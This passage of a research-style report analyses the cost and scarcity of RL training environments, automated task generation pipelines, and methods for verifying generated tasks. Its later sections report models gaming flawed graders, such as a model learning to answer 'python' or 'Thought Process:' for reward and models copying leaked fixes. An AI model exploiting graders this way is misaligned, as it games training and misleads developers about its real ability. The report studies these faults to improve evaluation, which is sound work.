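If Greenblatt's lower compute estimates are right, cheaper construction would let a budget buy much more training than Mechanize's figures suggest. Automation also matters more for the most elaborate tasks. A few tasks cost $20,000 to build. Even if each also needs $2,400 of compute, cutting the construction cost to $10 would let the same budget cover about nine times as many. These are presumably also the hardest tasks for AI systems to build.

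Longer rollouts, by contrast, raise the cost of training on each task, so automating construction saves a smaller share of the total. If construction stayed at $1,000 while compute per task rose fivefold to $12,000, automation would let the same budget cover only 8% more tasks. All these figures assume that a task built for $10 teaches the model as much as the one it replaces, and they leave out any extra cost of checking it.

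### A cheap input can still be scarce

An input is expensive if it takes up a large part of a lab's budget. It is scarce if the lab can't easily get more of it and would gain a lot from having more. Scarce inputs are often expensive, because buyers who run short bid up the price and the higher price attracts new supply. If supply can't respond quickly, though, a lab may have money left over and nothing good to spend it on.

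The invented lab described earlier has 100 engineers. At 20 hours per task, they build 10,000 tasks a year, while the lab has enough compute to train on 50,000. At $1,000 to build a task and $2,400 to train on it, construction costs $10 million and the available compute costs $120 million, so construction is only 8% of the total. But if AI systems could supply equally good tasks without limit, the lab could train on five times as many, rather than 1.4 times. The 1.4 figure assumes that a lab short of tasks can buy more at the going price, which this lab can't. The real gain would be less than fivefold, because the lab would already have been using the spare compute to run more rollouts on each task or for something else.

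The people Barber and Denain interviewed describe a shortage of this kind. One founder called keeping up quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck that people see". Another said the difficulty of making more tasks of the required quality kept the company from earning more, which means customers were willing to buy more tasks than it could make.

Supervisors seem to be scarcer than professionals in general. Mercor says its network contains more than five million experts, according to TrustList, but a neolab researcher told Barber and Denain that it is difficult to find people to oversee the construction of environments. Supervisors usually need a long time to learn the field, the current models and the ways a grader can fail. Higher salaries can move them between companies but don't quickly increase their number.

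Some specialists are also scarce. Peter McIntyre told Transformer that this is true of top red-teamers, who are experts in attacking AI systems. Mercor's five million experts would not help him much if few of them can do this work.

Labs that buy from many small vendors still have to manage them. More than 35 companies now sell environments, and Kourabi and Patel report that almost all have fewer than 20 employees and serve one to three customers. They think Anthropic works with more than a dozen of them, partly to drive down prices. They believe Anthropic keeps this manageable by making vendors follow set technical frameworks in most fields and by building a platform for dealing with them. OpenAI uses fewer vendors and is building its own team to produce human data, which saves it the vendors' margins but means it has to manage the work itself.

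The products of past labor can be scarce too. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups just for their private code repositories, which contain real software that vendors can turn into new tasks. These repositories took years of programming, so nobody can quickly reproduce them by hiring more people.

Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, or roughly $57 million for each of its about 35 employees. That price is hard to explain by the cost of the tasks they write. It makes more sense if Google thinks it couldn't assemble an equally good team quickly, or wants to keep this one from its competitors.

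Anthropic's spending also suggests this, though less clearly. If it was willing to spend $1 billion and spent a few hundred million at most, it may not have found enough good environments to buy. But the $1 billion was only a figure under discussion, and Wing VC's estimate of what it spent leaves out environments that Anthropic built itself or bought in other fields. Anthropic may also have decided that more environments weren't worth the money, which would fit Greenblatt's view that AI research would not be much worse off with a quarter as much expert data.

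### Compute is scarce as well

A lab with good environments may still be unable to get enough chips to train on them. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year on computing capacity, and that even this was not enough to meet demand. The cost per unit of compute was falling fast, but usage was growing faster.

Financing seems unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's construction plans. So labor and compute are both scarce in the sense that labs want more of each than they can get quickly, although spending on compute is growing several-fold a year. A lab could find out which shortage matters more by comparing how much a model improves with another $10 million worth of good tasks and with another $10 million worth of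 RL compute.

Demand for human experts has kept growing even as AI systems do more of the building. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (Riley 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). It also plans to open an office in Asia and win more Chinese model developers as customers (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). If AI could already fully replace expert labor, Mercor's customers would have little reason to buy more of it. But investors may be betting on customers other than foundation-model companies, which Mercor expects to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, according to 茄子.

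Mercor's sales are growing more slowly than its customers' compute. In July, Mercor expected its annualized revenue to rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion by December, a pace that would roughly double it in a year, while Anthropic's compute spending quadruples. But if rollouts also become five times longer each year, as Mechanize assumed, four times the spending on compute would pay for rollouts on only 80% as many tasks, unless the cost per token falls. Labs would then need better tasks more than additional ones. A task that takes a model 500,000 tokens is also likely to take a person longer to build and check than a shorter one, so the shortage of labor could persist even if the number of tasks stopped growing.

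## How much of the building can AI systems do already?

AI systems can write simple environments from scratch for a few dollars each and turn existing software into thousands of training tasks. People still supply most of the starting material and make most of the decisions about what is worth building.

### From a theme to a working game

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOENV*, describe a pipeline that turns a short theme into a playable game. In one of their themes, the player is trapped in a dream, moves between strange rooms through colored doors, and has to find a portal to wake up. AutoEnv builds a game from a theme in five steps:

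1. A language model expands the theme into a description of the goals, rules, state variables and rewards. In the finished dream game, the player has 40 steps to find a key and carry it to the room with the portal. In "anti-gravity" rooms, the red and blue doors swap destinations.
2. The description becomes a structured configuration file. It specifies how each action changes the world, what the player can observe, how the game puts this into words, and how to generate levels.
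3. Coding agents read the file and write the game, a level generator, a validator for the levels and instructions for the player. Each level is a task, and the reward rule is the grader. The dream game gives 1 for reaching the portal in time with the key, and 0 otherwise.
4. The agents run the code, collect the error messages and edit the program until it passes basic tests, for up to 40 rounds.
5. The pipeline puts the game through three checks and discards it if it fails one.

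First, a simple agent briefly plays the game to see whether it crashes or hangs. The generator then produces up to 15 levels, and the validator checks, for example, whether the player can reach the goal. Finally, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 play the game. If the weaker model consistently earns higher rewards, the rewards probably have little to do with skill.

The team ran 100 themes through the pipeline, using Claude 4 Sonnet as the builder. A language model wrote all the themes, but a person reviewed 25 of them before any coding began. The reviewer listed ambiguities and missing details in each theme, and the model revised it to address them. For example, the first draft of the dream theme said only that there "might be" a special key. The table converts the published success rates into numbers of games.

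| Stage | Themes without human review | Themes with human review |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 75 | 25 |
| Code ran | 66 | 24 |
| Generator produced valid levels | 64 | 23 |
| Passed the two-model check | 45 | 20 |
| Share that survived | 60% | 80% |

Only ten of the 35 failures were games that wouldn't run. Another 22 ran and had valid levels, but failed the two-model check. So the builder was better at writing working code than at designing a game that rewards skill, and human review seems to have helped most with the design. But the sample is small, and if five more of the reviewed themes had failed, the two groups would have had the same success rate.

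### What does the $4.12 pay for?

Zhang and colleagues give an average cost of $4.12 per environment. The 75 themes without review averaged $4.33 and the 25 with review averaged $3.48, which gives $4.12 across all 100. The figure is therefore the cost of one attempt, whether or not the resulting environment works. The 100 attempts cost $412 and produced 65 working environments, or $6.34 each.

| | Cost per attempt | Share that survived | Cost per surviving environment |
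|---|---|---|---|
| Without human review | $4.33 | 60% | $7.22 |
| With human review | $3.48 | 80% | $4.35 |
| All themes | $4.12 | 65% | $6.34 |

The team then selected 36 of the 65 games for a benchmark, aiming for variety and leaving out those that were too easy or too hard. The total cost comes to $11.44 per selected game.

These costs presumably include model fees but not the reviewer's time. If so, review saves money only when it costs less than about $2.30 per theme, which buys less than five minutes from a reviewer earning $30 an hour. If review takes longer, it is cheaper to let the AI system fail more often, as long as the automatic checks catch the failures.

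The 36 games in the benchmark are small, averaging 471 lines of code and six possible actions, so we can't infer much from their cost about the cost of environments like the $300,000 replica of Slack. But they aren't trivial to play. Seven language models each averaged between 12% and 49% of the available reward. In a smaller experiment, every model and learning method scored zero on one memory game, which could mean that the game is very hard or that it is broken.

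A success rate also depends on what the checks cover. All the games that a language model wrote for *PlayTrain* (2026) passed validation on the first try, but the validation covers only whether a game follows a standard programming interface and gives the player proper observations. The dream game could pass even if its portal never opened.

### Rewriting an environment

Coding agents can handle much larger programs when they have an existing one to copy. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026), agents using Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a relatively cheap model, wrote all the code for high-speed versions of five environments.

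| Environment | What the agents started from | Agent cost | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 225 lines of already fast code | $0.05 | 42× |
| Game Boy emulator | about 26,000 lines | $0.43 | 1.5× |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | a physics simulator | $3.26 | 37× over the standard version, 1.04× over Google's fast one |
| Pokémon card game | 29,000 lines | $4.98 | 6.6× |
| Pokémon battle simulator | more than 100,000 lines | about $6 | about 22,000× |

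The $6 figure is an estimate based on five of the battle simulator's roughly 30 modules. The speedups are for training, except for HalfCheetah, where they compare simulator speeds. Rewriting saves compute as well as labor, because simulation can take 50–90% of the time in conventional RL, which trains small neural networks. With the rewritten single-player environments and a network of 200 million parameters, that share fell to 4% or less.

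Rewriting an existing program is easier than inventing a task because the old program defines the correct behavior. An agent can start both versions from the same random seed, feed them the same actions and compare every observation and reward. Any difference, apart from tiny rounding differences in the physics, is a bug, so nobody has to judge what the program should have done. Karten and colleagues ran this comparison for 100 episodes per environment. They also trained players in one version and tested them in the other, and performance matched within preset margins. AutoEnv has no original to compare a new game with, so it relies on indirect signs, such as whether the stronger model wins. Rewriting an existing program also skips the step of choosing what to simulate, which people had already done for Pokémon battles.

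People still wrote the prompts and designed the structure of the tests. That structure mattered a great deal for HalfCheetah. When the agent could compare only whole episodes, it failed to produce a correct simulator in 42 rounds. It could detect that the robot moved wrongly but couldn't trace this to faults such as a wrong sign in one of the forces. With separate tests for each component, it finished in five rounds. In the battle simulator, component tests caught 68% of the bugs, while whole-episode comparisons caught only 8%.

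The card game is closer to inventing an environment, because no version suitable for training existed. The team extracted the rules from official web pages, built a slow version from them, and had agents translate that into a fast one. An early attempt used rules from a different card game, but the tests and a check of the rules caught the mistake. Comparing the two versions can show that the fast one matches the slow one, but any misreading of the rules in the slow version would carry over.

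### Making tasks from software that works

Task builders can get some of the same advantage by starting with working software and breaking it. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a pipeline that inserts bugs into existing code and writes matching bug reports. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for the command line, CLI-Gym, in which agents deliberately damage a working setup and the task is to repair it. An agent could also make the earlier calendar task this way, by breaking the leap-year rule in a working calendar program and keeping the original line as the reference solution.

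New tasks are cheap to make when they reuse existing environments. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes a generator that wrote command-line tasks for 136 existing environments. The process accepted 105 tasks and cost $113.66 in total, or about $1.08 per accepted task, excluding the cost of evaluating the tasks and building the original environments.

The tasks were long despite their low price. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of the 105, and 44 of those scored at least 40 on a measure of how many rounds of interaction a task requires. The team could compare 35 of the solved tasks with older ones from the same environments, and the new task required more rounds every time. Labs were paying $200 to $2,000 for a task in January 2026, so $1.08 is less than 1% of the market price, though nobody has shown that a lab would accept these tasks as equal to the ones it buys.

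Graders for office software are also starting to take less human labor to produce. The pipeline in *SCALECUA* (2026) writes tasks in which a model operates desktop applications and scientific software, and it writes a custom program to grade each task. It produces about 35,000 candidate tasks a day with more than 100 workers running in parallel. Mindrift expects a practiced author to spend five hours on a task, so writing 35,000 by hand would take 175,000 hours, or most of a year's work for the invented lab's 100 engineers.

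About 94.5% of the generated graders run. Reaching that rate takes several AI reviewers. Removing the one that judges the candidates lowers the rate by 32.2%, more than removing any other part. A grader that runs can still give the wrong score, so the number of sound tasks per day is lower than 35,000, perhaps much lower.

### What DeepSeek discloses

Large developers use such methods to train the models they release. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is unusually specific, listing 85,267 tasks for training agents.

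| Type of task | Number of tasks | Setting | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | real search tools | written by AI |
| Software repair | 24,667 | real code | taken from existing sources |
| Problems solved by running code | 5,908 | real notebook software | taken from existing sources |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | built by AI | written by AI |

AI systems wrote the prompts for 64% of the tasks but built the setting for only 5%. For the rest, the model worked with real tools that people had made.

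The general tasks come closest to fully automated construction. An agent starts with a category, such as planning a trip, and collects data from the internet into a database. It writes tools for querying the database, then a simple task, a solution and a program that checks answers. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the solution or the program. It then makes the task harder step by step, adding tools if necessary.

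In DeepSeek's example, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that doesn't repeat a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The budget for meals and the required restaurant ratings depend on the price of the second day's hotel. Finding a plan that fits takes a long search, but a short program can check whether a plan fits. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments with an average of 2.4 tasks each. This method suits tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Much professional work, such as writing a persuasive legal brief, is hard both to do and to check.

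To build software-repair environments, DeepSeek collected millions of GitHub bug reports that came with a proposed fix. Language models and simple rules filtered the reports, and an agent installed the software. The pipeline accepted an environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no previously passing tests. The agent did the setup that Pan, Wang and colleagues had done by hand in 2024, and did it for about ten times as many tasks. The pipeline still needed bugs that programmers had already reported and fixed, and at most about one in a hundred of these became a task.

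By September 2026, DeepSeek was training its models to build tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company rewards the model for building tasks that are difficult and free of critical flaws. It calls the model's ability to build its own tasks "far from perfect", but credits synthetic data and environments with essentially all of the gains from this stage of training.

Several agents now divide the work of building a coding task. One decides whether a project can run in a container and be tested automatically, picks a starting point in the project's history, and plans what the grader should check. Another sets up the container, writes the tests and the prompt, and removes traces of the solution. Several more attempt the task. An inspector reads these attempts to look for factual errors, ways to cheat, and mismatches between the prompt and the grader. If it finds any, a repair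 agent fixes them and the inspector checks the task again. At Mechanize, engineers still do this inspection and repair.

People are involved mainly at the start. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners use the latest model in their daily work and can choose to share their sessions with the company. DeepSeek keeps the coding sessions in which the task was complex or the model did badly, and turns them into environments. For office work, it builds imitations of the business software that appears in the data and uses employees' complaints to recreate situations in which the model failed. The other main source is GitHub projects that enough users have starred to show approval.

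So people still show DeepSeek where its model fails, but they no longer have to do it by writing tasks. This takes little extra labor, because they were doing the work anyway. It also gives companies with many users an advantage, if those users agree to share their data. DeepSeek would get no such failures from a field where nobody uses the model yet.

### Where other builders get their material

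Other projects also draw on things that people have made. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) collects programming interfaces from public directories, documents on scientific topics, and bug reports and code changes from software projects. It either builds new environments from this material or modifies ones it has already verified, for example by giving them a new task or inserting a fault. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering, started from real work scenarios in the semiconductor industry, which experts had reviewed and a pipeline then turned into environments and multi-step tasks. The team later used the same pipeline for game development, so a new field may not always need a new pipeline.

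*Agent-World* (2026) describes more than 2,000 generated environments, of which 1,978 remained after filtering. They have more than ten tools each on average. For some of the tasks, an AI system wrote both the solution and the checking program, and the project kept a task only if an agent solved it at least twice.

*ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the decision about what to build. A search agent identifies areas that the environments built so far don't cover and finds documentation for real online tools that would fill the gaps. A coding agent then builds a working imitation of each tool, with its own database, and a testing agent sends back error reports until the imitation passes. This produced 85 environments with 842 tools in seven fields, including finance, travel and office work.

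The search agent chooses areas that the collection doesn't yet cover. This criterion is easier to meet than Mechanize's rule that a task must expose a gap in the best models, because the model may already handle a missing area perfectly.

The human work behind all these pipelines is hard to express in hours per task, because a pipeline can run many thousands of times after engineers design it. If ten engineers each spent a year, or 2,000 hours, on a pipeline that produced 20,000 usable tasks, the average would be one hour per task. At 200,000 tasks, it would be six minutes. The average would keep falling until the engineers had to rebuild the pipeline for a stronger model or a different kind of work.

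### Is a 27-hour time horizon enough?

In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that an AI system would need to complete tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, with 80% reliability, before it could build good environments mostly on its own. He expected this around 2028. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in METR's latest measurements, public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, but with 50% reliability.

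Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the 80% horizon must be shorter than 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, which suggests that the 80% horizon lags behind by a fairly steady amount. The table shows when the 80% horizon would reach 24 hours from three assumed current lengths, if it doubles every 3.6 months as the 50% horizon recently has.

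| Assumed 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Hours in November 2026 | Reaches 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 9.0 | April 2027 |
| One fifth | 5.4 | July 2027 |
| One tenth | 2.7 | October 2027 |

On these assumptions, AI systems would reach Greenblatt's threshold somewhat earlier than he expected. Progress has sped up since he made the guess. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time for that year at around 135 days, or about four and a half months. At that pace, the date in the last row would move later, to January 2028.

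Greenblatt's threshold may be too strict for some kinds of environment. AutoEnv was useful with a 60% success rate. A builder that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per good environment on average, while one that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25. Each good environment from the less reliable builder therefore costs only 1.6 times as much, provided that the lab can recognize failures cheaply. If the lab can't tell good environments from bad ones, half of the training set from that builder will be faulty.

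The threshold may also be too lenient, because METR's headline figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and whether an environment is worth training on is partly a matter of judgment. METR tested that judgment more directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An evaluation has the same parts as an RL environment, so this result is evidence against fully automated construction. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training tasks, because a training set can include thousands of variations on familiar problems, while METR's researchers presumably wanted new evaluations that would teach them about frontier models.

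These results fit Greenblatt's view in August 2026 that AI systems were already good at building environments if they had some idea of what to build. Writing and debugging an environment seems to have become easy for them sooner than coming up with a good idea for one, and a single time horizon can't capture this difference.

### Which steps still need people?

In the table below, "automated" means that AI systems do nearly all the work on each new environment, even if people designed the pipeline. "Assisted" means that people still do a substantial part of that work.

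| Step | Status in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to teach | Mostly human | DeepSeek learns from its employees' failed sessions, and experts review the scenarios for *Micius-Flash*. Xu and colleagues automate the search for gaps in coverage. |
| Finding source material | Automated, but people made the material | Agents and scripts collect code, bug reports and tool documentation. |
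| Installing existing software | Automated for many code projects | DeepSeek's setup agent prepared tens of thousands of environments. |
| Rewriting an environment to run faster | Automated once people have designed the tests | Karten and colleagues paid between $0.05 and about $6 for each environment. |
| Building a new setting | Automated for small games and simple tools, assisted for faithful copies of complex products | AutoEnv's games average 471 lines, while vendors still hire developers to copy websites. |
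| Writing prompts and reference solutions | Automated where a program can check the answer, assisted elsewhere | DeepSeek's trip-planning tasks need no human author, but lawyers and bankers still write tasks in their fields. |
| Writing graders | Automated for checkable results, assisted for open-ended work | *SCALECUA* generates a grading program for each task, while Mechanize's engineers still revise theirs. |
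| Adjusting difficulty | Automated | DeepSeek's agents make tasks harder in steps, and its repair agent adjusts checks that are too easy or too hard. |
| Testing and repair | Automated at DeepSeek, assisted at Mechanize | DeepSeek uses separate agents to attempt, inspect and fix each coding task. |

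## What does it cost to check that a generated task is sound?

An AI system can write a command-line task for about a dollar, while the compute to train on a task can cost hundreds of dollars or more. Before training on a task, a lab wants to know that a high score will reflect good work. The verification cost is the labor and compute needed to check this.

### Four ways a task can be faulty

The calendar task, in which a program rejects 29 February, could go wrong in four ways:

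- The task is unsolvable, perhaps because the container lacks a library that the program needs. Every rollout scores zero, and the lab wastes the compute.
- The grader rejects right answers. The tests might call a helper function by a name that appears only in the human fix. Training then discourages good repairs, or every rollout scores zero and the task looks unsolvable.
- The grader accepts wrong answers. If the tests try only 29 February 2024, a patch that makes an exception for that one date passes, and training reinforces it.
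- The solution has leaked. The model may find the fix in the repository's later history or remember it from pretraining, and training then rewards looking up answers.

Widely used benchmarks contain such faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called "get_annotation". The prompt never mentions that name, so many correct solutions fail as soon as the tests start. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, leaked answers to some models, which copied fixes from the projects' histories. The testing firm Artificial Analysis then dropped the benchmark from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

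*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare math answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Of 226,000 rejected answers in one audit, 38.5% were correct, usually written in an unexpected notation, format or language. Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong code. On 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests. When language models wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Language models used as graders usually lean towards accepting, and some have approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

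### How much do wrong scores hurt training?

RL can tolerate many errors if they are random. Suppose a grader reverses all the scores in a group of rollouts with probability $p$. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)\hat A + p(-\hat A) = (1-2p)\hat A.$$

If the grader reverses 20% of groups, the average push still points the right way, but at 60% of its normal strength. If it reverses 50%, the average push is zero.

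*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested how grading errors affect training by reversing some of the grader's verdicts while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 374 short Python problems. Reversing the verdicts for whole groups of rollouts did little harm at moderate rates, but the score dropped substantially once the rate reached 40%. Reversing the verdicts on individual rollouts was more harmful, probably because it distorts the comparison within a group. For example, if the grader mistakenly accepts one failed rollout in a group with 63 other failures, that rollout gets a very large advantage.

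The errors in this experiment changed each time the model attempted a problem, so they could cancel out, but a wrong test in a generated task stays wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes closer to that situation by replacing some of the correct answers used for grading with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, models in most settings performed about as well as when trained on correct answers, though some were affected less than others.

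Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some earlier experiments with supposedly 100% wrong answers had accidentally included right ones, which made RL look more tolerant of wrong answers than it is. After removing the right answers, they measured a clear loss in performance. They also used data with real human mistakes to train models to write database queries, and existing algorithms for noisy data did not make up for the damage.

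| Fault in the scores | How often | Effect on the trained model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of a whole group reversed | 20% of groups | within 1 point of normal training | Plesner and colleagues |
| Scores of a whole group reversed | 30% of groups | about 2 points lower | Plesner and colleagues |
| Scores of single rollouts reversed | 10% of rollouts | about 4 points lower at its best | Plesner and colleagues |
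| Wrong math answers, taken from the model's own mistakes | 10% of problems | 1.5 points lower | Gupta and Joshi |
| Wrong math answers, taken from the model's own mistakes | 100% of problems | 9.8 points lower | Gupta and Joshi |
| Human mistakes in database tasks | as they occur in real data | 5–12% lower accuracy | Zhu and Kang |
| Grader accepts any answer containing "python" | every such answer | 0.6% correct instead of 85.6% | Gupta and Joshi |

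Plesner and colleagues' results are averages over a few training runs, and the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. Even so, the result in the last row is far worse than the others. In that experiment, the model learned that writing "python" always earned a reward and all but stopped solving the arithmetic problems. When a similar trick worked only half the time, it earned too little reward for the model to adopt it. Graders can also fail this way without being sabotaged. One model trained against a language-model judge ended up giving "Thought Process:" as its answer 94% of the time.

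A grader can also be too lenient without doing much damage. Weak tests on short Python problems raised one model's training score by 8.4 points but hardly changed its accuracy on other problems, and the model did not learn to exploit the tests over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's structure matters more than its frequency, and that the most important factor is whether the model can find a way to trigger it.

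This is a particular risk with generated environments, because one pipeline may write thousands of graders. If they all share a flaw, the model has many chances to discover the trick and can use it on every task, whereas different flaws in each grader act more like random noise. Adding some well-graded tasks may not be enough to repair the damage. In the experiments with built-in tricks, preventing collapse required a correct grader at every second training step, and the model still kept producing the trick.

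Most of this evidence comes from small models on short problems. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family. None used faulty graders to train agents on long tasks, which is the case that matters most for labs buying or generating environments.

### Why are the hardest tasks the hardest to check?

Suppose a pipeline generates 100 tasks and ten are broken in a way that makes them impossible to pass. The model also fails 10% of the 90 sound tasks on every attempt, which is nine tasks. It therefore never solves 19 tasks, and 10 of these 19, or 53%, are broken. In general, if $b$ is the share of tasks that are broken and $u$ is the share of sound tasks the model never solves,

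$$P(\text{broken} \mid \text{never solved}) = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)u}.$$

A lab can discard all 19 without any human labor. But it then loses the nine sound tasks that are slightly too hard for the model, some of which might become learnable later in training. To keep those nine, somebody has to review all 19. The table shows how this changes as the model improves, if 10% of tasks are always broken.

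| Share of sound tasks the model never solves | Never-solved tasks per 100 | Share of these that are broken | Reviews per sound task rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 18% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 19 | 53% | 2.1 |
| 2% | 12 | 85% | 6.6 |

A stronger model solves more of the sound tasks but cannot legitimately pass the broken ones, so broken tasks make up a growing share of the tasks that remain unsolved. Generating harder tasks would bring that share back down, unless harder tasks are also broken more often, which seems likely because they have more parts that can go wrong.

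OpenAI ran into this problem with SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults. The tests required specific implementation details in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked for features that the prompt never mentioned in 18.8%. The rest of the faulty tasks had other problems.

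That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, and three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. At least six engineers independently reviewed each audited task, for a total of more than 800 reviews, or about ten for every faulty task they found.

Tasks with a very low pass rate are not much safer than tasks with a pass rate of zero. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong attempts at random, an impossible task still has a 47% chance of at least one "success" in 64 rollouts, which is enough to clear the minimum that several labs and vendors use. With the same grader, if the model correctly solves a sound task 1% of the time, about half of the accepted attempts would be wrong. If it solves the task half the time, only about 1% of them would be.

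Leaks cause the same confusion. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the prompt did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A filter that keeps any task solved at least once would have kept all 31.

AI graders also seem to get worse as problems get harder. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model grading without reference answers rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. As the model producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the grader caught fell from 68% to 17%.

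### What each check consumes

Builders combine several checks, because each one misses faults that another can find.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a reference solution | unsolvable tasks, graders that reject this solution | graders that reject other right answers or accept wrong ones | little compute, plus the work of writing the solution |
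| Have several models attempt the task many times | unsolvable tasks, tasks that are too easy | the difference between broken and very hard, passes from leaks or luck | compute |
| Try to cheat the grader | lenient graders, leaked solutions | tricks that the attacker does not think of | mostly compute, some labor |
| Have AI systems inspect the task and the attempts | mismatches between prompt and tests | faults that the models have in common | compute |
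| Have a person solve the task blind | unsolvable tasks, unclear prompts, graders that reject right answers | many lenient graders | as many hours as the task takes |

When a reference solution exists, running the grader on it is the check that takes the least work. This would catch the defective AI-written tests described above, which rejected a solution known to be right. But it covers only one way of solving the task. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, each task author therefore also wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). If that solution failed, the grader was too rigid.

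Solving the task repeatedly uses much more compute. Sixty-four attempts by one model would cost $480 based on Mechanize's estimate and about $6 to $64 based on Greenblatt's. If that model is the one being trained, the lab can reuse many of the attempts for training, while attempts by other models serve only to check the task.

Compute can also replace human labor in testing whether a grader can be cheated. More compute found more faults: the attacker that broke 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks broke only 18.4% when limited to one attempt per task. In the same study, an automated loop repaired nine of 11 cheatable coding tasks for a total of $3.60, or 40 cents per repaired task. For FrontierCode, people tried to pass with deliberately bad solutions, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, and Cognition's coding agent Devin looked for further tricks. One founder told Barber and Denain that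 checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

The most direct way to tell a hard task from a broken one is a blind solve, in which a person attempts the task without seeing the solution. Another founder said a task with a 0% pass rate is acceptable if a second annotator has solved it blind. Longer tasks cost more to check this way. METR's latest time horizon has reached 27 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, one blind solve of a task that long would cost $2,700, which is more than Mechanize's estimate of the compute cost of training on a task. If tasks keep growing as fast as the time horizon, a blind solve would take ten times as long a year later.

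### When the checkers share a blind spot

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than you might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. One study in the survey found that nine frontier models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes. If reviewers each missed 20% of faults independently, two would both miss 4% of faults, and nine would all miss almost none. More sophisticated ways of combining the nine models' votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

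The risk is probably greatest when one model writes the task, solves it and inspects the result. It may misread the prompt the same way each time, so a wrong solution passes a wrong test and the inspection misses the error. Models may also favor their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference could approve a mediocre reference solution because it resembles what the model would have written.

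OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, compared AI and human reviewers. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. The agents and researcher identified 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers identified 249.

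The two routes differed most on lenient graders. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault engineers chose most often was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, compared with 4.1% on the agents' route. A model can learn to exploit such tests, so missing them may do more harm than missing an unsolvable task. But the engineers needed 1,430 individual reviews, while the agents' route used one researcher's judgment per task and flagged four-fifths as many tasks. Neither route's count includes any faults in the 445 tasks that the first filter did not flag.

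### Would a maintainer accept the work?

A task can pass all these checks even if its grader measures the wrong thing. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with the original human fixes for comparison. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch.

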